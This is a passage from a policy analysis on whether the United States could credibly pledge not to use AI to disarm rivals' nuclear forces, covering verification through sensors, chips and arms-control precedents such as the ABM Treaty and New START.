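AI progress could change this quickly. If the rival became 90% sure that such an advantage was possible and 90% sure that the United States was about to gain it, the risk would rise to about 40%. The rival would then wait only if it put the chance that the United States would use its advantage below about 25%. A pledge would have to halve the rival's estimate of that chance, which is hard but much easier than removing all doubt. The pledge might need to last only until the rival caught up or found another defence.

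Persuading a state to give up frontier AI could require more than persuading it not to start a war. Suppose being overpowered would be a loss of 100, and the state could keep itself safe by staying in the AI race, at a loss of 5. It would then agree to give up frontier AI only if it put the risk of being overpowered afterward below 5%, so the 12.5% risk that was low enough to prevent war would be too high. But a state far behind in AI might face a 10% risk even if it kept racing. Its expected loss from racing would then be 15, so it would accept the 12.5% risk. A restraint pledge is therefore more likely to satisfy states with little hope of catching up than a close competitor such as China.

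### Making the promise costlier to break

Diplomatic assurances alone are what game theorists call cheap talk, because a government can give them regardless of its intentions. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that President Trump and President Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included this. The dialogue and incident channel that the two countries agreed to in September also lack enforcement and verification, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reported that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks those modest results may be close to the most that US-China relations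 allow. Regular talks could still help with the type-shift problem, because each new government would have to repeat the promise or visibly drop it.

Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could also make it harder for a president to break the promise, for example by giving Congress a larger role in decisions to attack. A 2014 bill would have required consultation before a "significant armed conflict", which it defined as combat involving members of the armed forces that lasted more than a week or that the president expected to last that long. That definition might not cover a disarming strike, which could be over within hours, or a cyberattack on a command network, which might involve no combat troops.

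Secrecy within the government is another obstacle. The Pentagon keeps its most sensitive weapons in Special Access Programs and can limit reports on some of them to a few people on the congressional committees. Patell and Guest propose ending these limits for weapons developed with AI. Russia and China would not see the reports, but more people in Washington could object. Announcing the change could also backfire by suggesting that the United States was about to acquire such weapons.

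More radical measures would put something valuable at risk. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, on the understanding that the host would seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. A state strong enough to disarm a nuclear power might be able to retake the chips, although it would have to attack the host and its victim at the same time. The arrangement would work better for a promise not to attack than for a restraint pledge, because the host would know when a war had begun but might never learn that the United States had trained software to find mobile launchers.

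Another possibility is an automatic penalty, such as a switch that cuts the power to American military data centres if sensors detect an American first strike. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, UN sanctions would similarly return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to prevent it. But false evidence of an attack could set off the switch, and Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept any such measure today.

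The strongest assurance in their analysis is a foreclosure guarantee, which would make it nearly impossible for the United States to break its promise. The United States could build AI systems that lacked the dangerous abilities or reliably refused to use them, or weapons that worked only in defence. Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably. Even if they could, a permitted system might invent a better civilian sensor that could also find submarines, or help to build a successor without the restrictions. A guarantee broad enough to prevent both could block much useful science.

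Patell and Guest conclude that credible restraint is difficult if a rival is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, and more feasible if the rival is unsure. The pledge is therefore most useful early, while rivals are still unsure what AI can do.

### Promising sovereignty or a balance of power

A lagging state's bargaining power is also greatest early on, and it may want to use that power to get something better than a restraint pledge, which is a kind of sovereignty guarantee. Aarne and Petrie describe an alternative, a balance-of-power guarantee, which would stop any one state from getting too far ahead in AI.

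States could cap the computing power used to train models or the total number of chips in their data centres. Both caps would be relatively easy to check, but better algorithms would keep making the same chips more useful. States could instead cap what AI systems can do, if they had tests that developers could not cheat. States could also share access to the leading models, or develop frontier AI only in a joint international project. Or they could give each bloc the power to disable much of the others' AI hardware, which would let a lagging state insist that a leader slow down or share its technology.

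These arrangements require less trust in the leader's future intentions, because other states keep some ability to respond if the leader becomes aggressive. They also reduce what it could gain by breaking its word. Aarne and Petrie think leading states would vastly prefer a sovereignty guarantee to these arrangements, because it would let them keep their technological lead.

Suppose a lagging state thinks it would face a 12.5% risk of being overpowered under a restraint pledge and a 3% risk under a balance-of-power guarantee. If it counts being overpowered as a loss of 100 units, the guarantee is worth 9.5 units more to it than the pledge. It should hold out for the guarantee unless the leader offers something of similar value, such as a share of the economic gains from AI.

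A state that gives up frontier AI cannot have full equality in it, and the closest substitute would be shared access to the leader's models. Aarne and Petrie describe chips that would let other states run a model privately but not copy it, and that the leader could not switch off. A state with such access would depend less on the leader's good behaviour, though it would still be using a model its rival designed.

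### Gradual progress and the case against trust

How much a pledge can achieve also depends on how suddenly AI advances. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a February 2026 essay for a RAND project, expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and unevenly across fields. Under those conditions, no single moment would let one state dominate the rest. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and that both show restraint in using new AI capabilities. He says the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem, but thinks promises could be a base for stronger measures.

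Gradual progress would ease the power-shift problem. A leader that kept smaller promises as its power grew would give its rivals better evidence than a single declaration could, and time to respond if it broke a promise. But Mazarr also wants the United States to keep investing in AI so that it never falls decisively behind, and to make its society and AI industry harder to attack. His argument therefore supports promises between near-equals more than promises to a state that has given up frontier AI.

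Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that states could not trust such assurances. They write that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. They expect that a leading power that fully automated its AI research would reach superintelligence within months or years, leaving little time to build trust. In their view, states should threaten to sabotage any rival AI project that seems likely to produce dominance, and combine those threats with verification. Mazarr answers that no state could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in a rival's territory without using nuclear weapons, and that each side's intelligence about the other would be too poor to justify starting a war.

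Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja do not consider whether a state could earn trust by demonstrating restraint. The disagreement is partly about how strong the promise is. Hendrycks and Khoja argue persuasively against relying on a bare statement of peaceful intent, but the credible threat of sabotage in their own proposal would give the leader more reason to keep a pledge. The threat would work best before the leader had moved or protected its data centres, so it would help less with a promise that had to last for decades.

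Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are more hopeful because they see the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to cooperate as long as it expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. They argue that racing would endanger the leader too, through war, loss of control over AI and damage to liberal democracy. These dangers give a state good reason not to race, but less reason to keep a restraint pledge once it has safely gained a large lead, because by then it would have escaped at least some of them.

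### Compared with a promise of non-aggression

The 2026 US National Defense Strategy contains a more general assurance. Mondo's *Nova Nacionalna odbrambena strategija SAD*, a Bosnian news summary, reports that the strategy says the United States wants a favourable military balance in the Indo-Pacific but does not aim to dominate, humiliate or strangle China. The United States loses almost nothing by giving this assurance, partly because it would be hard to prove that any particular act had broken it.

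A restraint pledge can be more specific than a non-aggression promise, which is broken only by the attack itself, when it may be too late to respond. A restraint pledge could ban large sensor networks or interceptor fleets. These take years to build, so rivals might discover a breach while they could still respond, which would partly solve the power-shift problem. A leader that kept the pledge would also leave its rivals able to retaliate, giving it a strong reason to keep its other promises to them.

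In other ways the restraint pledge is harder to believe than a non-aggression promise. Everyone can see an invasion, but a government could use a classified computer to develop launcher-finding software for years, and no one outside would notice. A non-aggression promise also fits most of what the United States already says about its armed forces, while a restraint pledge would forbid it from improving at a mission those forces still have. If the leading AI power secretly broke the pledge and succeeded, its victim would lose the ability to retaliate just when it most needed to punish the breach.

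## Checking restraint through sensors and weapons instead of AI software

Other states could hardly catch a government secretly training software to find missile launchers, but they might notice the satellites, ships and missiles it needed to use that software. An engineer can copy a trained model onto a few drives, retrain it and delete the evidence. A general model may be able to read radar images without retraining. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that independent experts can check, such as the neutrons a missile's warheads emit. Nobody has an equally reliable test for what an AI system might do.

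Aarne and Petrie think states could feasibly restrict some technologies that clearly threaten deterrents, such as advanced missile defence. But to rule out methods of attack that nobody has yet imagined, states would eventually have to monitor their rivals' entire research systems.

Checking hardware could work because a disarming strike needs much more than a good AI model. The attacker has to collect data, send it for analysis, pass the results to its weapons and hit the targets before they move. Its forces also have to practise doing this together. If inspectors can confirm that one essential part is missing, they do not need to know how good the software is.

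Checking sensors and weapons works only if other states discover a build-up early enough to respond. Their warning time is the time the build-up takes minus the time they take to notice it. If a sensor network takes six years to build and others notice after two, they have four years to complain, leave the agreement or protect their forces. A state that had given up frontier AI might need more than four years to restart its programme, so it could detect the violation and still not be ready in time. New software may take only days to install and leave no outward sign, in which case other states would get no warning.

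### What outsiders could see

The table covers the main systems an attacker might need. Prompt strike weapons are missiles and aircraft that can hit a target soon after a sensor finds it. The build-up times are rough judgements for a state with strong industry.

| System | What is visible | Who could see it | Time for a large build-up | Legitimate uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seabed sonar arrays | Cable-laying ships and shore stations, rarely the sensors | Satellites, and navies searching their own waters | Weeks or months for a strait, a decade or more for an ocean | Guarding cables, finding attack submarines, detecting earthquakes |
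| Sonar ships and patrol aircraft | Shipyards, airfields, towed equipment, patrols | Satellites and nearby navies | Several years | Protecting merchant ships, search and rescue |
| Uncrewed underwater vehicles | Large ones in port, small ones hardly at all | Satellites, or inspectors at factories | A few years, less once factories exist | Clearing mines, surveying, inspecting cables |
| Radar satellites | Launches, orbits, radar signals | States with space-tracking equipment, skilled amateurs | One to four years with existing factories | Mapping, disaster relief, treaty monitoring |
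| Interceptors | Silos, large radars, flight tests, satellites in orbit | Satellites and space-tracking equipment | About ten years for a national defence | Stopping small attacks |
| Prompt strike weapons | Silos, submarines, forward bases, flight tests | Satellites and ships near test ranges, or inspectors for warhead numbers | About a decade for a new missile, much less to add warheads to old ones | Deterrence, conventional war |

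Russia and China could do much of this monitoring themselves. Pakistan and North Korea have far fewer satellites and would have to buy images or rely on what another government tells them.

The most useful limits are those that better software cannot offset. A radar satellite can observe a launcher only while the launcher is in view, so the number of satellites and their orbits determine how long a launcher goes unobserved. Software might estimate where the launcher went during that gap but could not observe it. A cap on sonar sensors is weaker because better processing lets each sensor cover more of the sea.

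An attacker's communications and exercises may also reveal its preparations. Seabed sensors need cables or transmitters, and satellites need ground stations. Other states could watch for exercises in which many ships and aircraft hunt several submarines at once, or for flight tests in which a missile changes its target after launch. But forces can practice much of this in simulators, and navies already hunt their own submarines in training.

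### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 protected the deterrents of the United States and the Soviet Union by limiting hardware. Each country agreed not to defend its whole territory, so that the other's missiles could still get through. Under the text published by the Federation of American Scientists as *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, each side could defend one area around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. The two areas had to be at least 1,300 km apart so that they could not merge into a regional defence.

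A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site and 100 interceptors for each side. The Soviet Union chose to defend Moscow, where it had already completed launch sites with 64 interceptors, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *History of Russia's Anti-ballistic Missile (ABM) System*.

A limit on the number of interceptors would not have been enough. Pimpale puts the chance that one of today's American interceptors hits its target at 55%. At that rate, 100 interceptors would let about 345 of 400 warheads through, but if a first strike had left the victim with only 40 warheads, about six would get through. The treaty therefore also required all interceptors to stand within 150 km of the centre of the defended area, and it banned mobile, sea-based, air-based and space-based systems.

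Other rules made it harder to expand a permitted missile defence system quickly. Neither side could build launchers that reloaded rapidly, or make its air defence missiles able to stop long-range ballistic missiles. Since outsiders could not see that ability directly, the treaty also banned testing air defence missiles "in an ABM mode". The American negotiators explained that this included firing one at a target that flew like a long-range missile. Other states could observe such a test without knowing anything about the missile's electronics.

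The treaty focused on radars because a country can hide interceptors but not a radar the size of a large building. The Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) sets out a limit for phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically and can follow many objects at once. Outside the permitted sites and test ranges, a radar's average power in watts multiplied by its antenna area in square metres could not exceed three million. An antenna measuring 30 by 40 metres would reach the limit at 2.5 kilowatts, about the power of an electric kettle.

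Early-warning radars could be larger, but new ones had to be on the edge of the country and face outward. A radar there can detect an incoming attack but is of little use for guiding interceptors that defend the interior. The treaty thus used location and direction as evidence of purpose. It also exempted radars for tracking satellites or verifying treaties, and this exemption soon caused trouble.

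Each side used its own satellites and other remote sensors, known as national technical means, to check the other's compliance. Both promised not to interfere with the other's sensors or hide violations. A joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, dealt with complaints. The treaty did not provide for inspectors.

### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

*History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) traces the treaty's best-known violation to September 1979, when the Soviet government approved a new set of early-warning radars. One of them, near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, would have closed a gap in coverage towards the north-east. But it was about 750 km from the nearest border and faced across some 4,000 km of Soviet territory (*Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation*, Los Angeles Times, 1989).

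An American satellite first detected the site in July 1983, several years into its construction. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* attributed the delay to cloud and the long Siberian nights. The United States found the radar about four years after its approval and about four years before it could have been of any use, as it was then due to start operating in 1987.

American officials feared that the radar would direct interceptors across much of Soviet Asia. A 1985 US government report, quoted in *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, warned that radars of this kind could provide a base for defending the whole country. The Soviet Union answered that the radar would track satellites, which the treaty allowed. Podvig rejects that explanation because the radar was the same type as the early-warning radars at Pechora and Gabala. Vitaly Katayev,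 a Soviet official, conceded in a December 1986 note published by George Washington University that the radar faced the wrong way and contradicted the treaty.

Outsiders could soon judge for themselves. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987) reported that in April 1987 *Jane's Defence Weekly* published a Swedish commercial satellite picture that appeared to confirm the American charge. Moscow also allowed a tour of the site, which the Los Angeles Times' *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk* suggested might be a tacit admission of a mistake. Construction stopped in October 1988. A year later Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar "directly and openly violated the ABM treaty", and he implied that the military had misled the country's leaders about it. Workers began to dismantle the radar in the spring of 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station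 Being Dismantled* (1990).

The checks worked in the sense that the United States found the radar before it could do any harm. But almost seven years passed between its discovery and the start of demolition, largely because the exemption for tracking satellites shifted the question from where the radar was to what it was intended for. Podvig's account suggests that the radar was for early warning, so American fears about its purpose may have been wrong even though the violation was real. A restraint pledge would face the same problem if it limited radar satellites but exempted those for "civilian" use.

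The United States also had leverage. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted a treaty on strategic weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reports that the United States demanded that the radar come down before the two countries concluded it. A state that had given up frontier AI might have little to withhold from a leading AI power it caught cheating.

Both sides complained about each other's radars, and the Soviet Union objected to American ones in Greenland and England. The Moscow Times' *Russia Says US Radar Violates ABM Treaty* later quoted a Russian general who claimed that a radar in Norway was part of a future American missile defence. Interceptors caused similar arguments. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* explains that the ABM Treaty did not precisely distinguish the defences it limited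 from those against shorter-range missiles, so the Clinton administration had to negotiate a distinction.

### The American withdrawal

The treaty ended because the United States no longer wanted it. Either party could leave on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardized its "supreme interests", and President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001. In the notes in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, the United States said that other states and groups were seeking weapons of mass destruction and long-range missiles, and that it needed to defend its national territory against them. It did not accuse Russia of cheating. *Statement on Formal Withdrawal From the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (Bush, 2002) confirmed that the withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002.

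Russia lost the legal protection of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty six months after the United States gave notice of withdrawal, but American hardware changed much more slowly. More than 20 years later, the United States has 44 ground-based interceptors against intercontinental missiles, fewer than half the number the treaty allowed, although it uses them for the national defence that the treaty banned. A promise about hardware can therefore keep protecting a state for years after the other side abandons it. A leading AI power that withdrew from a promise about software might be able to use the forbidden programs the same day.

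The treaty also tried to deal with unforeseen inventions. If either side created missile defences based on "other physical principles", the parties would discuss specific limits on them. The right to request such talks would be worth less to a forgoing state, which might be far weaker by the time it needed them.

### Where counting hardware fails

Checks on seabed arrays would work much better in an ocean than in a strait. An ocean-wide network would need so many sensors that nobody could lay it unnoticed, but a single ship that appeared to be repairing a cable could lay a row of 25 across the Miyako Strait to listen for Chinese submarines. China could search the strait, but the sensors would be small and hard to find in such busy waters, and finding none would not guarantee that none would be laid the following month.

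A limit on radar satellites is hard to define because a government could also buy images from companies or get them from allies. If it kept 20 satellites of its own and bought data from four companies with 20 each, it could use images from 100. A limit that covered all of these satellites would restrict a growing civilian industry, including companies in countries that had not signed the agreement. Without such a limit, the gaps in coverage that protect mobile launchers will shrink even if the leading power keeps its promise.

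Better software can also make an unchanged sensor more effective at tracking targets, as the Congressional Budget Office's simulations of radar satellites over North Korea showed. A rival that only counted the satellites would not detect the improvement.

The argument for hardware checks is weakest where the attacker already has most of the hardware it needs. The United States has accurate missiles, radar satellites and a worldwide communications network. To attack a small country's mobile launchers, it might lack little besides good software. Inspectors could then look only for changes in the weapons, such as the ability to receive new coordinates in flight. A rule against testing that ability, modelled on the ABM Treaty's ban on certain tests, would be easier to check than a rule about what a missile contains. The tests would probably have to include transmissions to the missile and a visible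 change of course, though a state might test the receiver and the steering separately.

A cyberattack on a command network needs almost no special hardware. The attacker uses ordinary computers and staff with the same skills as those who protect its own networks. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge this gap when they discuss limits on military forces, saying it is hard to predict whether AI could greatly increase a state's power without new physical systems, for example through cyberattack or better strategy.

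### What AI chips could add

Chip-based verification might fill part of this gap. Aarne and Petrie study a design in which each AI chip shares a tamper-resistant case with a second processor that records or restricts what the chip does. A state could use these records to prove certain facts about its training runs without handing over its models. If AI systems running on such chips eventually did most of a country's research, monitoring the whole research system might be more feasible than it sounds. Aarne and Petrie still expect it to be intrusive and very challenging.

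It is hard to decide what the chips should look for when checking a restraint pledge. A count of calculations shows the size of a training run, but not whether the model learned to recognize whales or submarines. Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that software can distinguish AI training from other computing with 95% accuracy when the owner of the computers cooperates. Nobody has systematically tested the software against owners who try to disguise their work. Even if it were perfectly accurate, it would not show what a model was being trained to do.

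A chip could also record a digital fingerprint of the data used to train an AI model on it. Inspectors would need fingerprints of the forbidden data for comparison, and the leading power would be very unlikely to supply a list of its secret submarine recordings. The chip designs are even less suited to checking weapons. Aarne and Petrie doubt that a chip could easily detect whether it was controlling a drone, and they worry that a state would swap the chip for an unrestricted one when a war began.

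A model that only recognizes launchers could also be small enough to train in secret. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) say in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At the same power per chip, 100 chips would use about 100 kilowatts and fit in an ordinary building. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as violations require less computing power, finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail. The research group Epoch AI looked only for large facilities and has located those that house about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It has traced 15.7 million chips to their owners, but much less is known about the other 4.5 million.

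The technology is not ready either. Ansari rated 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and found that the least mature are those most needed for treaties, including meters built into chips and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model. Ansari cites estimates that building such mechanisms into chips would take 18 months to four years, and that deploying them widely enough would take another four years. A programme started now would therefore finish between about 2032 and 2034.

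Checking the location of chips is closer to being practical. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within two milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than 300 km away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes this method as novel but, unlike established on-site inspections, not invasive. It suggests that governments could try such methods in enforcing export controls before relying on them in an international agreement.

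These methods would be better at showing that a state had given up frontier AI than at showing that the leading power was keeping its pledge. The leading power could train a model on monitored chips for a permitted purpose, then copy it to a few unmonitored military computers. Random tests would be unlikely to catch a small amount of tampering. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing one chip in every 1,000 before delivery. This would give a 63% chance of testing at least one tampered chip if there were 1,000 of them, but only a 0.1% chance if there were one. They warn that one tampered chip may be enough to smuggle out a powerful model.

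### Which promises others could check

A limit on missile defence is the easiest part of a restraint pledge to check, because interceptors, large radars and flight tests are visible and a national system takes years to build. Outsiders would also have a good chance of noticing an ocean-wide sonar network or a new kind of long-range missile in time. They could count radar satellites but would learn little about what the owner did with the images. They would probably miss a short row of sensors in a strait, and they could not confirm that a government had stopped improving its software or preparing cyberattacks on command networks.

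These checks would therefore help Britain and France, whose submarines hide in the open ocean, more than Pakistan or North Korea, which depend on mobile launchers. A verified limit on interceptors could help all four, since a few surviving missiles would have a better chance of getting through. But for the smallest forces the limit would have to be very low. If six warheads survived a first strike, today's 44 American interceptors would probably stop them all, assuming the same 55% hit rate and no decoys. One or two warheads would get through on average if the limit were ten interceptors. The United States is unlikely to scrap three-quarters of its interceptors to reassure North Korea, because it built them largely to defend against that country.

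## How the pledge would affect arms control verification

A satellite image that shows how many mobile launchers Russia has parked at a base also shows where they are. The count helps to verify a treaty and their location helps to plan an attack, so AI that analyzes such images quickly is useful for both. A restraint pledge that stopped a government from using AI to find another state's launchers could therefore hinder arms control.

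### How START I counted launchers that could hide

National technical means are the remote sensors a state uses to check compliance with treaties. They include camera and radar satellites, and the ships, aircraft and ground stations that track missile tests from outside the other country. Two treaties on long-range weapons, START I (1991) and New START (2010), kept the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty's bans on interfering with these sensors, for example by jamming a satellite, and on concealing weapons in ways that impeded verification. But both allowed ordinary cover and concealment at missile bases, because a mobile launcher that could never hide would be of little use.

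Satellites could count silos reliably, but mobile launchers were harder to count. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes how this problem held up the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections of almost any missile-related site at any time, then concluded that it could not give Soviet inspectors the same access to its own factories. The two sides settled on a narrower arrangement in which American inspectors would watch one Soviet missile factory, using a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving it was of a banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones.

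START I had to do more because it allowed mobile intercontinental missiles and had to count them. Each side declared its bases and kept its road-mobile launchers in "restricted areas" of up to 5 square km, with at most ten launchers in each. The launchers could leave for exercises within a larger deployment area of up to 125,000 square km, slightly smaller than Greece. Up to seven times a year, the other side could ask for a display at a base of its choice. The crews then had 12 hours to open the shelter roofs and bring the launchers into view of satellites.

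American inspectors also lived beside the Votkinsk plant, where Russia assembled its mobile missiles, and checked what left it. Every mobile missile had a registered serial number. An unregistered missile would be a violation wherever inspectors found it, so the United States did not need to know where all the registered ones were.

These rules made the launchers easy to count in peacetime and easy to destroy in their garrisons, but START I let a state disperse them in a crisis to protect them. One warhead that destroys any launcher within 4 km would cover a whole restricted area, but covering a full-sized deployment area would take about 2,500. AI could upset that compromise if it made dispersed launchers easy to find.

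New START kept the declared bases and serial numbers, along with data exchanges twice a year and up to 18 inspections a year. It dropped the displays, the size limits on restricted areas and the resident factory inspectors. Russia instead had to give 48 hours' notice before a new missile left the plant.

### After New START

New START's inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, blaming Western support for Ukraine, but promised to stay within the treaty's limits, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026) explains that the two countries were left to rely largely on their own intelligence. The loss of inspections hurt warhead counts more than launcher counts, because a satellite cannot see how many warheads a missile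 carries.

In September 2025 Russia offered to observe New START's main limits for another year, without verification. President Trump said the offer sounded like a good idea, but the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* found no sign of a reply before the deadline. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Washington wanted a new and improved agreement instead. Russia's foreign ministry had said the day before the treaty expired that neither side was bound any longer, but Wolf (2026) reported a week later that Russia would keep to the limits as long as the United States did.

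*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) also mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, which would have ended in August. In October the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that for the first time in history strategic nuclear stability had no legal framework, and that talks were urgent, according to the Bulgarian news report *Кремъл настоява за спешно подновяване на ядрения диалог със САЩ* (24 Chasa).

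Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and issued the *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (White House, 2026). They agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. But Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* notes that they set no timetable and did not mention a three-way agreement to reduce weapons, which China has long resisted because its arsenal is much smaller.

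The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* says Washington and Moscow had confidence in each other partly because each had promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means. That promise expired with the treaty, so any new agreement would have to restore it. If negotiators drafted a restraint pledge at the same time, they would have to decide what each side could do with its satellites and the AI that analyzes their images.

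### When transparency helps an attacker

Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare mainly because monitoring must reveal enough to make cheating unattractive, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. They call this the transparency–security trade-off.

Their model gives the first requirement a precise form. Leaving out the discount that states apply to future gains, a state will not secretly build weapons if:

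[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

λ is the chance that the secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors detect it if it has not yet succeeded. *S* is what the agreement can offer the state for complying, *G* is what the state gains from success compared with being caught, and *k* is the cost of the effort. The left side is the expected loss from being found out, and the right side is the expected profit from cheating.

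Suppose the effort has a 10% chance of success, *S* is 20, *G* is 100 and *k* is 1. Monitors then need at least a 39% chance of detecting the effort. If AI sped up weapons development and doubled the chance of success to 20%, with everything else the same, they would need at least a 94% chance. If monitoring good enough to catch more than 60% of cheating would expose the state to attack, an agreement would be possible only in the first case.

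In this theory, better satellites help arms control because they reduce the need for inspectors. Coe and Vaynman credit satellite surveillance with making the first US–Soviet limits on long-range missiles possible after similar talks had failed in 1964. But they assume in their model that a state's own satellites do not change who would win a war. This is reasonable for silos, whose positions are already known, but it is a poor assumption for mobile launchers, because a satellite network good enough to count them everywhere might also be good enough to target them. The Belfer Center's summary of a later talk by Vaynman on new technology, *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, says that monitoring information can reveal other capabilities or targets.

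### A count, a location and a live track

How severe the conflict is depends on what the verifier needs to know. Suppose a treaty allows a state 100 mobile launchers and the state secretly builds 20 more. The table compares three kinds of information about these launchers.

| Information | Value to a verifier | Value to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Number of launchers, once a year | Reveals the extra 20, on average six months late | Shows how many targets there are, but not where |
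| Position of each launcher, once a day | Reveals the extra 20 within days | Shows where launchers shelter and how often they move |
| Live track of each launcher | Adds almost nothing about the number | Shows where to aim |

The verifier gets most of the value from the yearly count. Twenty extra launchers would be a serious violation, but a state that already had 100 could not suddenly disarm its rival with 20 more, so a delay of six months would be tolerable. Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that a limit of 100 warheads needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because cheating would change the balance of power less.

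A live track is far more useful to the attacker than an older sighting, which quickly goes out of date. After five hours of driving at 40 km an hour, a launcher could be anywhere in a deployment area of the maximum size.

Daily positions are harder to judge, because launchers spend much of their time parked. If each one moves on average once a week, a day-old map would still be right for about 86 of 100 launchers. An attack based on it would miss about 14, probably too many for a disarming strike, but the map could make damage limitation much more attractive. It would also improve over time, as AI identified which launchers rarely moved and where the others went.

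### Too broad or too narrow

A pledge that banned any use of AI to find listed nuclear forces would also ban using AI to count them. This would make little difference at declared bases. If each restricted area held ten launchers, 100 launchers would occupy ten small sites, and one analyst could check pictures of all ten sites in a day.

Searching for undeclared launchers is a much bigger job. In 2017 researchers at the University of Missouri used image-recognition software to look for anti-aircraft missile sites in about 90,000 square km of south-eastern China. The search took 42 minutes, compared with about 60 hours for people working without the software. At those rates, searching all of Russia once would take about 11,400 hours without the software and about 133 with it. Mobile launchers are harder to recognize than anti-aircraft sites, which stay put and often have a distinctive layout,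 so these figures are only a rough guide to how much labour AI might save. That labour is scarcer than it was. According to the Federation of American Scientists, budget cuts at three US government bodies have reduced the country's capacity to carry out a successor to New START.

AI helps verification most in the search for hidden launchers, which is also the part of verification that most resembles targeting. A verifier that gave up this use of AI could still count launchers at declared bases but would be much less likely to find hidden ones.

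A narrower pledge, banning AI only when its purpose is to attack nuclear forces, has the opposite weakness, because a government could search for launchers every hour, keep the results, and call the programme treaty monitoring. The Soviet Union exploited a similar exemption when it claimed that its radar near Krasnoyarsk was for tracking satellites.

Drafters could instead limit what the software produces. They could allow it to count launchers at declared bases and search images at least a month old, but not to report current positions or send data to weapons. Verifiers would keep most of what they need. Other states still could not check whether the government ran the same software on newer images, but its own officials would know clearly what was forbidden.

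Verification rules also limit how a threatened state can protect itself. If a new treaty restored the old protections for monitoring satellites, a forgoing state could not legally jam a rival's radar satellites to hide its launchers. It would have to stay visible to the country best equipped to use AI against it. A believable restraint pledge could make that visibility acceptable, because information about launchers is less dangerous if the rival will not use it to target them. This is the best argument that the pledge would help arms control. If the forgoing state does not believe the pledge, it will want to hide more and will resist any treaty that prevents this.

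### Sharing less information

Giving verifiers information later or in less detail could ease the conflict. The closest practical precedent is the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly camera aircraft over one another's territory. It limited the cameras to a resolution of 30 cm and gave every member the right to copies of the pictures. A missile launcher is recognizable at that resolution, so the limit protected mobile forces less than the 72 hours' notice before a flight, which gave them time to move. The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

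A state could also prove where its launchers had been without revealing where they are. Researchers at Princeton University proposed a method in 2019 that uses cryptographic commitments. To apply it to mobile launchers, the owner would record each launcher's position every day, add a secret random number, and give the other side a digital fingerprint of the result. The fingerprint does not reveal the position, but it would no longer match if the owner later changed the record. The random number prevents an attacker from finding the position by calculating the fingerprint of every point on the map and looking for a match.

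A month later the verifier could pick an old satellite image that showed a launcher and ask the owner to open the matching record. If no record matched, the launcher was undeclared. In the example of 100 permitted launchers and 20 secret ones, checking ten randomly chosen sightings would expose at least one secret launcher about 84% of the time, if the secret ones appeared in images as often as the others. A state could lower those odds by keeping its secret launchers in tunnels. The owner would want to limit the number of requests, because enough old positions would reveal its crews' habits.

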